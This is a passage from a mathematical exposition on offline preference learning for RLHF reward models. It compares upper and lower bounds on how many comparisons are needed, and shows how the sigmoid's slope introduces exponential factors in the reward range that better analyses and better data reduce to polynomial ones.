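The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The last bracket was the dangerous one for the greedy policy. Here it is also at most zero whenever θ* is in the confidence set, because a minimum over the set can't exceed the value at θ*. Only the error on the best policy remains. Both θ* and the worst-case θ are within f of θ̂, so they are within 2f of each other, and Cauchy-Schwarz gives

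suboptimality ≤ 2f · ‖w(π*)‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The published theorem absorbs the 2 into its constant.

The bound is the product of the estimation error and the coverage of the best policy, π*, so poor coverage of other policies no longer weakens it. Because the average over prompts is inside the norm, the data only have to cover the best policy's average features, not its response to each prompt. The same proof works with any other policy in place of π*. If the data cover the best policy poorly but a decent one well, the learned policy is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as the decent one.

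Let Λ be the coverage norm of the best policy, and suppose Σ is invertible so that λ can be 0. Reaching a suboptimality of ε then takes a number of comparisons proportional to κ²Λ²d/ε². For 100 weights, a 5% chance of failure, gaps of at most 2 and Λ = 1, the explicit bound guarantees a suboptimality below 0.5 after about 204,000 comparisons. Raising Λ to 10 multiplies this number by 100, and raising the largest gap from 2 to 5 multiplies it by about 250.

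The slope also affects what the algorithm does, because κ is part of the radius f. In the earlier case of 100 weights and gaps of up to 10, f stays above 20, the largest possible error, until the dataset has about 170 million comparisons, so with fewer the confidence set contains every θ in the ball. The worst-case value of a policy is then about −B times the length of w(π), which doesn't depend on the labels, and the algorithm picks the policy whose average features are closest to v.

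### The reference vector

The vector v is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues explain it with the earlier example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), where Σ has a 1 in the lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. With v = 0, the squared coverage norm of the first response is

1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)

which grows without limit as λ shrinks. The 1/λ comes from the undetermined weight on the shared first feature. With v = (1, 0), the shared feature cancels and the squared norm is 1/(1 + λ), which is below 1.

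Subtracting v doesn't change the greedy policy, but it can change the pessimistic one, contrary to their claim that the resulting policy stays the same. If v equals the features of one of the two responses, that response has no penalty and the other has a penalty of about f. When f is larger than the fitted gap, the algorithm picks whichever response v matches, so v determines the default response. Their rule of thumb is to set v to the most common feature vector in the data.

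Minimising over a confidence set is hard for neural networks, so practitioners use approximations. Zhu and colleagues see their result as a theoretical reason for the penalty in InstructGPT's training that keeps the policy close to the original model, where the data are.

### What "minimax optimal" means here

A method is minimax optimal over a class of problems if no other method has a better worst case, up to a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues make this claim for pessimistic MLE over all problems where the coverage norm of the best policy, with v = 0, is at most Λ. Theorem 3.10 says that for d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and large enough n, every method has a suboptimality of at least

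CΛ·sqrt(d/n)

on some problem in the class. The upper bound has the same dependence on Λ, d and n, but it also has a factor of κ, which the lower bound lacks.

The proof shows why, using d/3 prompts with three responses each. Response a₃ has reward 0, and a₂ has reward 1/d + h for some small h. The reward of a₁ is either 1/d or 1/d + 2h, so a₁ is either h worse or h better than a₂, and the learner has to determine which for every prompt. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve a₁, so each prompt has about 6n/(dΛ²) useful labels, and sampling noise hides any h smaller than about Λ·sqrt(d/n). A learner that can't distinguish the two cases picks the wrong response for a constant fraction of prompts and loses h in reward on each of them.

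The proof sets B = 1 and keeps h below 1/(6d), so the reward gap between any two compared responses is less than 0.15. Annotators in these problems therefore choose the better response at most 54% of the time, and the sigmoid's slope at every gap is close to 1/4. A class with a larger B still contains these problems, so the lower bound still holds. However, the lower bound doesn't grow with B, while the upper bound grows exponentially.

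Pessimistic MLE is therefore minimax optimal if LB is treated as a constant, meaning that no method can improve on its dependence on coverage, dimension or sample size by more than a constant factor. But the theorem leaves open whether another method, or a better analysis of the same one, could avoid the dependence on κ. If gaps can reach 10, the upper and lower bounds on the number of comparisons differ by a factor of order κ², about 485 million. Determining how much of that factor is unavoidable requires a lower bound that includes the slope. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves another lower bound for every method that learns from a fixed dataset, but that bound also concerns coverage and dimension.

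Minimax optimality also concerns only the hardest problems in a class, so a minimax optimal method can be far from the best on an easier problem.

### General reward classes

Zhan and colleagues extend the argument to any class of reward functions that contains the true reward and whose rewards all lie between 0 and r_max. Such a class may have no parameter vector, and therefore no dimension d, so they measure its size by its bracketing number. A bracket is a pair of functions, one below the other and at most ε apart, that encloses the predicted choice probabilities of some of the rewards in the class. The bracketing number N(ε) is the smallest number of brackets that together enclose them all. An infinite class then behaves much like a finite class of N(ε) functions, with log N(ε) in place of d. For linear rewards, log N(ε) is at most of order d·log(BL/ε).

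Their algorithm, FREEHAND, follows the same plan as pessimistic MLE. Its confidence set contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the maximum, where ζ is a constant times log(N(1/n)/δ). It then picks the policy with the best worst-case value, measured relative to the average reward of a reference distribution over responses. This reference distribution serves the same purpose as v.

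The radius ζ of FREEHAND's confidence set doesn't contain κ, unlike the radius f of pessimistic MLE. If annotators compared only pairs with similar rewards, a wrong reward gap quickly lowers the likelihood, so the confidence set shrinks accordingly even when r_max is large. The slope enters only in the analysis. Reward functions in the set predict the choice probabilities on the data accurately, but converting an error in probability into an error in the reward gap can multiply the error by up to κ.

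To define coverage for a general class, take a candidate reward r and consider its errors in the reward gap between two responses. The coverage coefficient is the largest value over all r in the class, or zero if that is negative, of

(average error when the target policy writes one response and the reference distribution the other) / (root-mean-square error on the kind of pairs in the dataset)

For linear rewards, this ratio, when computed on the actual dataset, is at most the coverage norm from Theorem 3.2 with v set to the reference distribution's average features. More generally, suppose one source writes the first response in each pair and another, used as the reference, writes the second. If the first source gives every response at least 1% of the probability that the target policy gives it, the coefficient is at most 10.

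Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the target policy by at most

coverage coefficient · κ · sqrt( c·log(N(1/n)/δ)/n )

for a universal constant c. If the target is the reference distribution itself, the average gap error is zero and so is the coefficient. The learned policy is then at least as good as the reference, however flat the sigmoid is. With the source of the data as the reference, training is guaranteed not to make things worse, although for large r_max the theorem may promise little more than that.

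Zhan and colleagues also prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. If the target policy's probability of giving a response can be up to K times that response's probability under the data distribution, then for every method there is a problem on which its expected suboptimality is at least on the order of min(K − 1, sqrt((K − 1)/n)). Like the bound in Theorem 3.10, this one does not include the sigmoid's slope.

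For linear rewards under the Bradley-Terry model, their number of comparisons contains a factor of e^(2r_max), while the result of Zhu and colleagues contains e^(4LB). With r_max = LB = 5, these factors are about 22,000 and 485 million. Both are κ², and the first is smaller only because it assumes a narrower, non-negative range of rewards, which halves the largest gap between two rewards. The full ball of parameters doesn't satisfy this assumption, since it contains −θ for every θ and so includes negative rewards. The smaller factor therefore applies only to a restricted set of linear rewards.

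### Exponentially fast learning on a fixed problem

All these bounds shrink like 1/√n because they have to hold for the hardest problem at each n, and in that problem the best two responses get closer in reward as n grows. On a fixed problem with finitely many responses and a unique best one for each prompt, the policy's suboptimality is zero once the learner has identified the best responses. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) shows that the expected suboptimality in this setting falls exponentially in n.

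Their algorithm, RL-LOW, estimates gaps from win rates, without maximum likelihood or pessimism. For every pair of responses that annotators compared, it computes the fraction of wins, clips this to the range that the largest gap R allows, and takes the log-odds as the estimated gap. To estimate the gap between any two responses, it writes their feature difference as a weighted sum of compared differences, choosing the weights that minimise a proxy for the variance, and adds up the estimated gaps with the same weights. The formula for the weights shows that this is least-squares regression of the log-odds on the feature differences, followed by a greedy choice.

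For large enough n, the expected suboptimality is at most exp(−n/(C_up·H)), where

H = largest value, over prompts s and wrong responses a, of ‖φ(s, a*) − φ(s, a)‖²_(Σ⁻¹) / Δ_a²

and Δ_a is the reward gap between the best response a* and a. A problem is hard if some wrong response is nearly as good as the best one, or if the data say little about the difference between them. In the four-response example H is at least n, since annotators compared a₂ with a₃ only once, so n/H never exceeds 1 and the bound doesn't shrink.

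Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound for problems where one wrong response is at least four times as hard to rule out as any other. Each such problem can be paired with another, whose H is at most 8 times as large, so that any method's losses on the two add up to at least exp(−n/(C_lo·H)). They conclude that RL-LOW has the optimal exponent.

H does not contain the slope of the sigmoid. Chen and Tan call C_up and C_lo universal constants, but explain in a footnote that they depend on the bound on the rewards. In the proofs, C_up grows like e^(4R), while C_lo is 2e^(−R). The two exponents therefore depend on n and H in the same way but differ by a factor of order e^(5R), which is about 22,000 at R = 2. The condition that n be large enough contains another factor that grows with R, (1 + e^R)⁸, which is about 25 million at R = 2. Some of this dependence on R comes from loose analysis. The proof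 bounds the derivative of the log-odds by (1 + e^R)², but its largest value on the clipped range is κ, and using κ would reduce e^(4R) to about e^(2R).

In the paper's simulation, which has two prompts with ten responses each, RL-LOW overtakes pessimistic MLE after about 150 comparisons. The simulation doesn't test the role of the sigmoid's slope, because the largest reward gap is 0.45, at which annotators choose the best response over the worst only 61% of the time.

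Large reward gaps can make the best response easier or harder to find, and H doesn't distinguish between the two cases. If annotators compare two responses directly and the gap is 10, a majority vote of three picks the wrong one about once in 160 million times. Saturation helps in this case because the learner needs only the sign of the gap.

The sigmoid's small slope at large reward gaps does harm when the learner has to compare two responses indirectly. In the earlier example, the good responses a and b are 10 and 11 units better than the poor response c, and here each response has its own score. If half the comparisons are between a and b and half are between b and c, H is 2, and the chance of wrongly ranking a above b falls like e^(−0.06n). If half are instead between a and c and half between b and c, that chance falls only like e^(−0.0000035n), so the learner needs about 17,000 times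 as many comparisons. H only doubles to 4, which suggests that the learner would need just twice as many.

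## Is the exponential factor real when the data is fixed?

The guarantees so far are upper bounds, which show that a certain number of comparisons is enough but don't rule out a method that needs exponentially fewer. For a fixed dataset, whether the exponential factor can be avoided depends on which pairs the annotators compared. If the responses that matter appear only in lopsided pairs, where one response is far better than the other, no method can avoid the factor. If annotators also compared those responses with each other, the factor can disappear, even when other responses are far worse.

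### How much one comparison reveals about a gap

Suppose annotators compare the same two responses n times, and we have to decide from the results whether the reward gap is Δ or Δ + h, where Δ ≥ 0 and h > 0. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easy this is. It is the average amount by which one comparison raises the log-likelihood of the true gap relative to the false one. Let A(z) = log(1 + e^z), whose first derivative is σ(z) and whose second derivative is the slope σ'(z). If the true gap is Δ, then

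KL = A(Δ + h) − A(Δ) − hσ(Δ) = ½σ'(z)h² for some z between Δ and Δ + h.

The first equality follows from algebra and the second from Taylor's theorem. The sigmoid's slope falls as the gap grows, so the divergence is at most σ'(Δ)h²/2.

Divergences add up over independent comparisons, and the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality turns the total into a limit on every possible decision rule. The chance of a wrong decision when the gap is Δ, plus the chance of a wrong decision when it is Δ + h, is at least ½e^(−n·KL). To keep both chances at or below 5%, n·KL must be at least log 5, which requires

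n ≥ 2 log 5/(σ'(Δ)h²), or about 3.2·e^Δ/h² when Δ is large.

Telling a gap of 0 from a gap of 1 therefore takes at least 13 comparisons, while telling 8 from 9 takes at least 9,600. This kind of result is called a two-point lower bound because it considers only two possible values of the gap. It applies to every estimator, including maximum likelihood, so a better algorithm can't get around it. Zhu and colleagues use the same inequality in their lower bound, where every gap is close to zero.

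### Two good responses and a poor one

If the two good responses in the earlier example, a and b, were instead 8 and 9 units better than the poor response c, a would beat c 99.966% of the time and b would beat c 99.988% of the time.

Suppose annotators compare a with c and b with c, m times each. The standard error of the difference between the two win rates is sqrt((σ'(8) + σ'(9))/m). It shrinks to the size of the true difference, 0.00021, only when m reaches about 10,000, and a difference of one standard error is still weak evidence that b is better. If annotators compare a and b directly, b wins 73% of the time, and the gap from 50% equals one standard error after about four comparisons.

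The labels from c are so uninformative because only the upsets, the rare comparisons that c wins, help to rank a and b. When an upset happens, the loser is a rather than b with probability

e^(−8)/(e^(−8) + e^(−9)) = σ(1), or 73%,

up to a tiny correction. This is also the probability that b beats a in a direct comparison, so one upset is worth about as much as one direct comparison. But upsets happen only about once in 4,400 comparisons, so 20,000 labels contain four or five of them.

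The two-point argument shows that no method can do much better with these data. To rank a and b correctly at least 95% of the time, whether or not their rewards are swapped, any method needs at least 15,000 comparisons against c, however they are divided between a and b. A majority vote over 11 direct comparisons of a and b meets the same standard.

The largest reward gap is 9 and κ is about 8,100 in both cases, yet the number of comparisons needed differs by a factor of more than 1,000. That number depends on which pairs annotators compared as well as on the size of the rewards. A better opponent than c would also have reduced it. One standard error takes about 190 comparisons each against an opponent 4 units below a, and about 30 each against one 2 units below a.

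Nobody has to know in advance which responses are good. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, a third of the labels compare a with b, so 33 comparisons are enough for the 95% majority vote. An interactive learner can also choose which responses to compare as it learns.

### When every label agrees

If the gap between two responses is 8 and annotators compare them 1,000 times, the better response wins every time with probability σ(8)^1000, about 0.72. In that case, the average loss at a fitted gap u is log(1 + e^(−u)), which keeps decreasing as u grows and has no minimum, so the unconstrained MLE diverges to infinity.

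A single upset makes the MLE finite but doesn't make it accurate. With one upset in 1,000 comparisons, the fitted gap is log 999, or 6.9, and with two it is 6.2. The MLE from a dataset of this size is either infinite or at most 6.9, so it can't be near 8.

The 1,000 unanimous labels set a lower limit on the gap, because unanimity would occur less than 5% of the time if the gap were below 5.8. The labels set no useful upper limit, because unanimity is only 1.4 times as likely when the gap is 20 as when it is 8.

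Above 5.8, the developer's settings determine the estimate. If the norm bound B allows gaps up to 10, the MLE is 10, and if it allows gaps up to 20, the MLE is 20. Regularisation, another common fix, adds a penalty of λu²/2 to the average loss. The fitted gap is then 3.4 for λ = 0.01, 5.2 for λ = 0.001 and 9.3 for λ = 0.00001. The estimate may be near 8, but only if the developer happened to pick a suitable λ.

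Neither device helps to rank a and b. If annotators compare each of them with c 1,000 times, c loses every comparison with probability 0.63. The records of a and b are then identical, so the constrained MLE gives them equal scores for any norm bound B, and the choice between them is random. B determines only how far below them c scores.

When rewards depend on features, a dataset can be unanimous in a more general sense. As before, let x be the winner's features minus the loser's. The data are linearly separated if some nonzero θ gives θ·x ≥ 0 for every pair. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2026) explain in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* that the MLE exists exactly when the data are not separated, provided the feature differences span the whole space. Separation has two causes. More features leave more directions that might fit every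 label, and larger gaps make the labels agree more often with θ* itself.

The features determine how long separation lasts. In one case that Chardon and colleagues study, each entry of the feature differences is +1 or −1 at random. If θ* puts its whole norm B on one feature, every pair has a gap of exactly B, and upsets become likely only when n is around e^B. If θ* spreads the same norm over many features, the gaps vary and many are small, so upsets come much sooner. Two problems with the same parameter norm and the same features can therefore need exponentially different numbers of comparisons. So any guarantee for the MLE that assumes only light-tailed features must depend exponentially on B.

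### Exponential factors that come from the analysis

An exponential factor in an upper bound doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because the factor may come from a loose step in the proof, as part of it does in the work of Chen and Tan. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) corrects the same step in another paper, which had used

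|σ(z₁) − σ(z₂)| ≥ |z₁ − z₂|/(1 + e^R)²,

but the slope is never below 1/(3 + e^R) on the allowed range, so 3 + e^R can replace the squared denominator. At R = 10, this reduces the conversion factor from 485 million to 22,000, without any change to the algorithm or the data.

Some papers treat the exponential as inevitable without proving it. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), for example, calls the exponential dependence "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model". The paper introduces χPO, an algorithm that trains a policy directly on the choices and penalises it for moving far from a reference policy. For rewards between 0 and R_max, the algorithm's error bound contains e^(2R_max). The paper notes that all earlier work has an exponential dependence too, which is evidence about the available proofs but does not establish a lower bound.

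The exponent in the χPO bound is certainly not intrinsic to the problem. The bound of Zhan and colleagues has e^(R_max) for the same range of rewards, and by Cauchy-Schwarz its coverage coefficient is no larger than the coverage factor in the χPO bound. Each bound on the number of comparisons contains the square of its exponential factor, so at R_max = 5 the two differ by a factor of about 22,000. The extra factor probably arises because χPO allows fitted gaps of up to 2R_max, twice the largest true gap, so the smallest slope in its analysis is about e^(−2R_max).

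Chen and colleagues argue that for learners that gather their own comparisons, the exponential factor is a real weakness of existing algorithms and not just of their analysis. They explain that, as in the example of a, b and c, if the second response in each pair comes from a much weaker policy, the first nearly always wins, even when it is far from the best. Their argument is informal, not a lower bound, and concerns a particular way of choosing pairs, so it doesn't imply that every algorithm has the problem.

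Part of the κ² in Lemma 3.1 also comes from the analysis. The two-point bound has only one factor of κ, and *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) proves an upper bound on the squared reward error with only one factor of e^R.

### Published lower bounds that include the reward range

To match Lemma 3.1, a lower bound would have to grow like 1/γ², or κ², and none of the published lower bounds discussed here does. The main theorems of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhan and colleagues do not include the reward range, and the main lower bound of Shah and colleagues falls as the range grows.

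Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is infinite if the scores have no limit, and the proof relies on unanimous labels. With probability at least 2^(−n), the better item wins all n comparisons. In that case, the data are just as compatible with the true scores multiplied by any positive constant, so no estimator can recover the scale.

The same reasoning gives a finite bound when the largest gap is R. Suppose the gap between two responses is either R/2 or R. If n is at most e^(R/2), all n labels agree with probability at least 37% in either case. When they all agree, an estimator gives the same answer in both cases, so its error is at least R/4 in one of them. For gaps of 8 and 16, the probability of an error of at least 4 is therefore at least 37% in one of the cases until annotators have made about 3,000 comparisons.

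Chardon and colleagues describe a lower bound by Hazan, Koren and Levy that depends explicitly on the range. It applies to the excess loss, which is the expected logistic loss of an estimate minus that of the best θ in the ball. For some distributions, no method that outputs a single θ can achieve an excess loss smaller than order R/√n as long as n is below e^(cR) for some constant c. Standard large-sample theory predicts the much faster rate of 1/n, so for large R that theory may not apply to any dataset a developer could collect.

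This result has limited relevance to reward models because it covers problems where the labels need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, and it measures errors in predicting choices, not in rewards. Averaging the predictions of many θ can also avoid the limit, although the averaged predictions may not correspond to any single reward function in the class.

The closest published relative of the two-point bound is in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026). There, a learner has a list of pairs, chooses which ones to have labelled, and must determine which response is better in every pair. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it needs on average at least

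log(1/(2.4δ))/D

labels. Here D is the average KL divergence per label between the truth and the alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the learner labels the pairs in the best possible proportions. The same calculation works for proportions fixed in advance. Saturated pairs contribute less to D whenever the alternative is another large gap, so the bound takes account of the slope at each pair and not just of the worst slope. The paper's upper bound has a leading term that can exceed this lower bound by a factor of up to κ/8, which is about 2,750 when gaps reach 10.

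Two other lower bounds contain exponentials that have nothing to do with the flat part of the sigmoid. In the theorem from *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, there is one prompt with d responses, each with its own score. A reference policy writes both responses in every pair and strongly favours one response, so each of the others is about e^S times less likely to appear. Here S limits the size of the rewards divided by the strength of a penalty that keeps the learned policy close to the reference. For every method, the total error in the scores is at least of order

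d·sqrt(e^S/n)

in the worst case. The exponential measures how rarely the reference policy writes the responses that the learner needs to see. With a weak penalty, S can be large even when all the reward gaps are small.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much reward a policy can gain from n comparisons. They draw the reward of each response from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and assume that each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. However a method uses the labels, its average gain over a policy chosen without any knowledge of the rewards is at most

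τ·sqrt(2·log(1 + 2pn)).

The reason is that n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, and the best of 2pn normal draws is only about this far above the average. Even with p = 1, gaining 5 standard deviations takes at least 134,000 comparisons. The required number grows exponentially with the square of the gain because the data contains a limited number of responses. Noisier or flatter choice probabilities are not the cause, since the same limit holds when annotators always choose the better response.

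Aouad and colleagues also construct a fixed dataset that comes within a constant factor of this limit when the noise level is fixed. They take about √(2n) responses, have annotators compare every pair once, and pick the response with the highest fraction of wins. As the number of responses grows, the expected gap in reward between the chosen response and the best one in the dataset goes to zero. This schedule requires no prior knowledge of the rewards, but it ensures that annotators compare the best responses with each other. Responses a and b lacked that comparison because annotators compared them only with c.

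## When does the dependence become polynomial?

The proof of Lemma 3.1 treats every comparison as if its gap were the largest allowed. In most datasets only some pairs have large gaps, and the others carry far more information. Using each comparison's own slope in the analysis reduces the factor of κ² to κ for every large enough dataset. If enough pairs have small gaps, it replaces the exponential with a small power of the typical gap.

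### Giving each comparison its own slope

The Fisher information measures how much a dataset reveals about the weights. For linear rewards under the Bradley-Terry model it is the matrix

H* = average over the dataset of σ'(x·θ*) x xᵀ

The Hessian of the loss at θ* is the data covariance Σ with each pair weighted by the sigmoid's slope at its true reward gap.

The noise has the same weights. The variance of a residual is σ'(x·θ*), so the covariance of the gradient g at the truth is exactly H*/n, and

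expected value of ‖g‖² in the H*⁻¹ norm = d/n

The earlier proof combined the largest variance with the smallest slope, which no single pair can have. Near the truth the loss is almost quadratic with Hessian H*, so the error v of the MLE is close to −H*⁻¹g, and

‖v‖_(H*) ≈ sqrt(d/n)

This error does not depend on the slope at all. The slope returns when we convert the error into an ordinary gap error. Since H* is at least γΣ,

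‖v‖_Σ ≤ ‖v‖_(H*)/√γ ≈ sqrt(κd/n)

The number of comparisons therefore grows like κ rather than κ². For 100 weights, a 5% chance of failure, a gap error of 0.5 and gaps of up to 10, the number needed falls from 273 billion to about 12 million, provided n is large enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. The relevant κ here depends only on the true gaps of the compared pairs. If none of them exceeds 2, κ is 9.5, even if the norm bound B allows gaps of 10.

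The Fisher information H* also measures coverage better than Σ does. The earlier responses a and b are 8 and 9 units better than c. The variance of the estimated gap between a and b is about ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖²/n, with the norm taken in H*⁻¹. If half the comparisons are between a and c and half between b and c, the squared norm is 2/σ'(8) + 2/σ'(9), or about 22,000. If half are between a and b and half between b and c, it is 2/σ'(1), or about 10. With Σ in place of H*, the two values are 4 and 2.

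### Where the sample-size condition comes from

The quadratic approximation needs the slopes at the estimate to be close to the slopes at the truth. A property called self-concordance limits how far apart they can be. Differentiating the slope gives

σ''(z) = σ'(z)(1 − 2σ(z))

The last factor lies between −1 and 1, so |σ''| ≤ σ'. Equivalently, the derivative of log σ'(z) lies between −1 and 1. Integrating it from z₁ to z₂ gives

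e^(−|z₁ − z₂|)·σ'(z₁) ≤ σ'(z₂) ≤ e^(|z₁ − z₂|)·σ'(z₁)

An error of 1 in a gap therefore changes the slope by a factor of at most e, whether the true gap is 0 or 10. Abeille and colleagues also integrate the left-hand inequality to show that the average slope between z₁ and z₂ is at least σ'(z₁)/(1 + |z₁ − z₂|).

To apply this to the MLE, let M be the largest value of ‖x‖_(H*⁻¹) in the dataset. By Cauchy-Schwarz, no fitted gap in the dataset is off by more than M‖v‖_(H*). The gradient of the loss is zero at the MLE, so with v measured in the H* norm and g in the H*⁻¹ norm,

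‖v‖²/(1 + M‖v‖) ≤ −g·v ≤ ‖g‖·‖v‖

If M‖g‖ ≤ 1/2, then ‖v‖ ≤ 2‖g‖, which is the large-sample error up to a factor of 2. By the same argument, the loss rises in every direction beyond that distance, so the MLE exists. Since ‖g‖ is about sqrt(d/n), the condition is roughly n ≥ 4M²d.

This condition can bring back the dependence on κ, because M² can be as large as κ times the largest value of xᵀΣ⁻¹x. The average of xᵀΣ⁻¹x over the dataset is d, so if the pairs cover feature space evenly, the condition can require as many as 4κd² comparisons. For 100 weights and gaps of up to 10, that is about 900 million, far more than the 12 million needed for the error itself.

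For a single pair with a gap of 8, M² is 1/σ'(8), so the condition requires n to be about 12,000. The worse response wins about once in 3,000 comparisons, so 12,000 comparisons contain about four upsets, and the MLE is almost always finite.

### Normally distributed gaps

Suppose the gaps in a dataset follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The slope is large only for gaps within a few units of zero. When s is large, the normal density is almost constant over that range, at 1/(s·sqrt(2π)). The area under the slope is exactly 1, because the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1. The average slope is therefore about

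1/(s·sqrt(2π)) ≈ 0.4/s

At s = 10, the average slope is 0.04, almost 900 times the slope at a fixed gap of 10. About 16% of the pairs have gaps below 2, and they account for three quarters of the total slope. The advantage depends on having pairs with small gaps. If every gap were between 9 and 11, the average slope would be about 0.00005.

The information depends on the direction. Suppose that the feature differences are themselves normal, and rescale them so that their covariance is the identity. Then s is the norm of θ*. In a direction perpendicular to θ*, the features are independent of the gap, so the information is the average slope, 0.4/s. Along θ*, the value of x is the gap divided by s, so it is near zero for the close calls, which have steep slopes. The information there is about 1.3/s³. At s = 10, the information is 0.039 in a perpendicular direction and 0.0012 along θ*.

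The direction of θ* determines which of two responses is better, and its norm determines by how much. Large rewards make the norm hard to estimate, but they make the direction easier. In the guarantees of Chardon and colleagues, the errors are at most

direction: c·sqrt((d + t)/(sn))  
norm: c·sqrt(s³(d + t)/n)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), where c is a universal constant and s is at least e. The excess logistic loss is at most c(d + t)/n, which does not depend on s and matches large-sample theory up to a constant.

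These guarantees hold once n exceeds a constant times s(d + t). This condition is linear in s, and Chardon and colleagues prove that it cannot be weakened by more than a constant factor, because with fewer comparisons the MLE fails to exist too often. When n is well above both s and d but well below sd, the data contain upsets, so θ* does not fit every label. But some other θ almost always does, because there are d weights to adjust, so the data are still separated.

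For 100 weights and s = 10, large-sample theory gives a mean squared gap error of about 3,300/n on new pairs after n comparisons. Reaching a root-mean-square error of 0.5 therefore takes about 13,000 comparisons, even though a third of the gaps are larger than 10.

Earlier finite-sample analyses of the same problem were much looser. Chardon and colleagues describe one, by Chinot, Lecué and Lerasle, with a factor of e^(cs) in both the sample size and the excess loss. Another, by Ostrovskii and Bach, is polynomial in s, but it requires n to grow like s⁸d and has an extra factor of s³ in the excess loss. Both analyze the MLE, as Chardon and colleagues do, and differ from their analysis only in the proofs.

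### Three regimes for learning the direction

A learner that only has to rank responses needs the direction of θ*, not its norm. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2024) determines how many comparisons any method needs to estimate the direction to within ε when the features are normal. Up to logarithmic factors, this number has three regimes. The last column of the table omits constants and logarithms and uses d = 100 and ε = 0.1, an error of about 6 degrees.

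| Standard deviation of the gaps | Comparisons needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s below about 1 | d/(s²ε²) | 40,000 at s = 0.5 |
| s between about 1 and 1/ε | d/(sε²) | 2,000 at s = 5 |
| s above about 1/ε | d/ε | 1,000 at any s above 10 |

When s is small, annotators choose almost at random, and doubling every reward cuts the number of comparisons needed by a factor of four. In the middle regime the labels are more reliable, but only about one pair in s is closely matched, so doubling the rewards only halves the number. For very large s the labels are nearly noiseless. A direction that is off by a small angle ε misranks a fraction ε/π of the pairs, and the learner has to see enough pairs to include some of those. Increasing the rewards further does not change the number of comparisons needed.

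Hsu and Mazumdar prove the lower bounds for the first two regimes with Fano's inequality, which limits how well any method can distinguish many nearby parameters. The bound this gives falls to zero as s grows, so for the third regime they count the ways linear rules can label n pairs. Their upper bounds use several estimators, and they left open whether the MLE is optimal. The direction bound of Chardon and colleagues shows that the MLE is optimal in the middle regime. In the third regime, d/ε is smaller than sd, so the data are usually separated and the unconstrained MLE does not exist, but choosing the θ that misranks the fewest pairs still works.

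Estimating the reward gaps accurately is harder than estimating the direction. An error of ε in the direction produces gap errors of about sε, so ε must shrink like 1/s to keep them below a fixed size. With ε proportional to 1/s, the middle formula gives a number of comparisons proportional to sd. This number grows linearly with the typical gap, whereas the worst-case bound grows exponentially with the largest gap.

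### Which other features behave like normal ones

Light tails are not enough, as the earlier example with features of +1 and −1 shows. Chardon and colleagues identify a condition on the features, called the two-dimensional margin condition, that is sufficient for nearly the same guarantees as in the normal case and necessary up to logarithmic factors. Roughly one pair in s must have a gap of at most about 1, and among those pairs the features must still vary in every other direction.

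The second requirement matters for language models, where two responses can be nearly tied because they are nearly identical. Their gap is then close to zero, but so is their feature difference x, so the label gives almost no information about θ. A dataset whose only near-ties are near-duplicates would fail the condition.

Log-concave distributions, which include the normal distribution and the uniform distribution on any convex set, meet the condition for every θ*. For independent features of +1 and −1, the condition holds for s up to the order of √d when θ* points in a favourable direction, but only for s below a constant when the direction is unfavourable. Under the condition, the sample size and the excess loss are each larger than for normally distributed features by a factor of at most order log⁴(s).

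Chardon and colleagues also cover labels that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The MLE then estimates the θ with the lowest expected logistic loss. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess loss becomes (d + st)/n and the required sample size becomes s(d + st). The additional factor of s affects only the terms for the failure probability, so it has little effect at moderate confidence and in high dimension. They prove that this factor is unavoidable even for normally distributed features.

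### How logistic bandits moved κ out of the leading term

Much of this analysis comes from work on logistic bandits. In each of T rounds, a learner picks an action with features x of norm at most 1 and receives a yes with probability σ(x·θ*). Its regret is the total loss in the probability of a yes, compared with always picking the best action. Here κ is roughly e^B.

The standard approach is optimism, in which the learner picks the action with the highest probability of a yes that the data still allow. Its regret is then at most about twice the sum of its prediction errors on the actions it picks. Let V be the sum of x xᵀ over past rounds, plus a multiple of the identity. The first analysis, which Sarah Filippi and colleagues published in 2010, bounds each prediction error by a constant times

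κ·√d·‖x‖_(V⁻¹)

The squared norms ‖x‖²_(V⁻¹) sum to at most order d·log T over all rounds, because each observation in a direction shrinks the norm of later observations in that direction. Ignoring logarithms, the norms then sum to at most order √(dT) by Cauchy-Schwarz, so the regret is at most of order κd√T.

Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, trace the factor of κ to using the sigmoid's largest and smallest slopes together, although no point has both. Filippi and colleagues had conjectured, from a large-sample argument, that κ could be replaced by √κ. Proving this is harder for a bandit than for a fixed dataset, because the learner's choices depend on earlier answers. Faury and colleagues prove a new concentration inequality that allows for this dependence and uses the actual variance of each answer. Combined with self-concordance,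 this inequality gives a regret of √κ·d√T.

Their second algorithm removes κ from the leading term, the part of the bound that dominates for large T. They split the prediction error into two parts:

slope at x · √d · ‖x‖_(H⁻¹) + κ · d · ‖x‖²_(V⁻¹)

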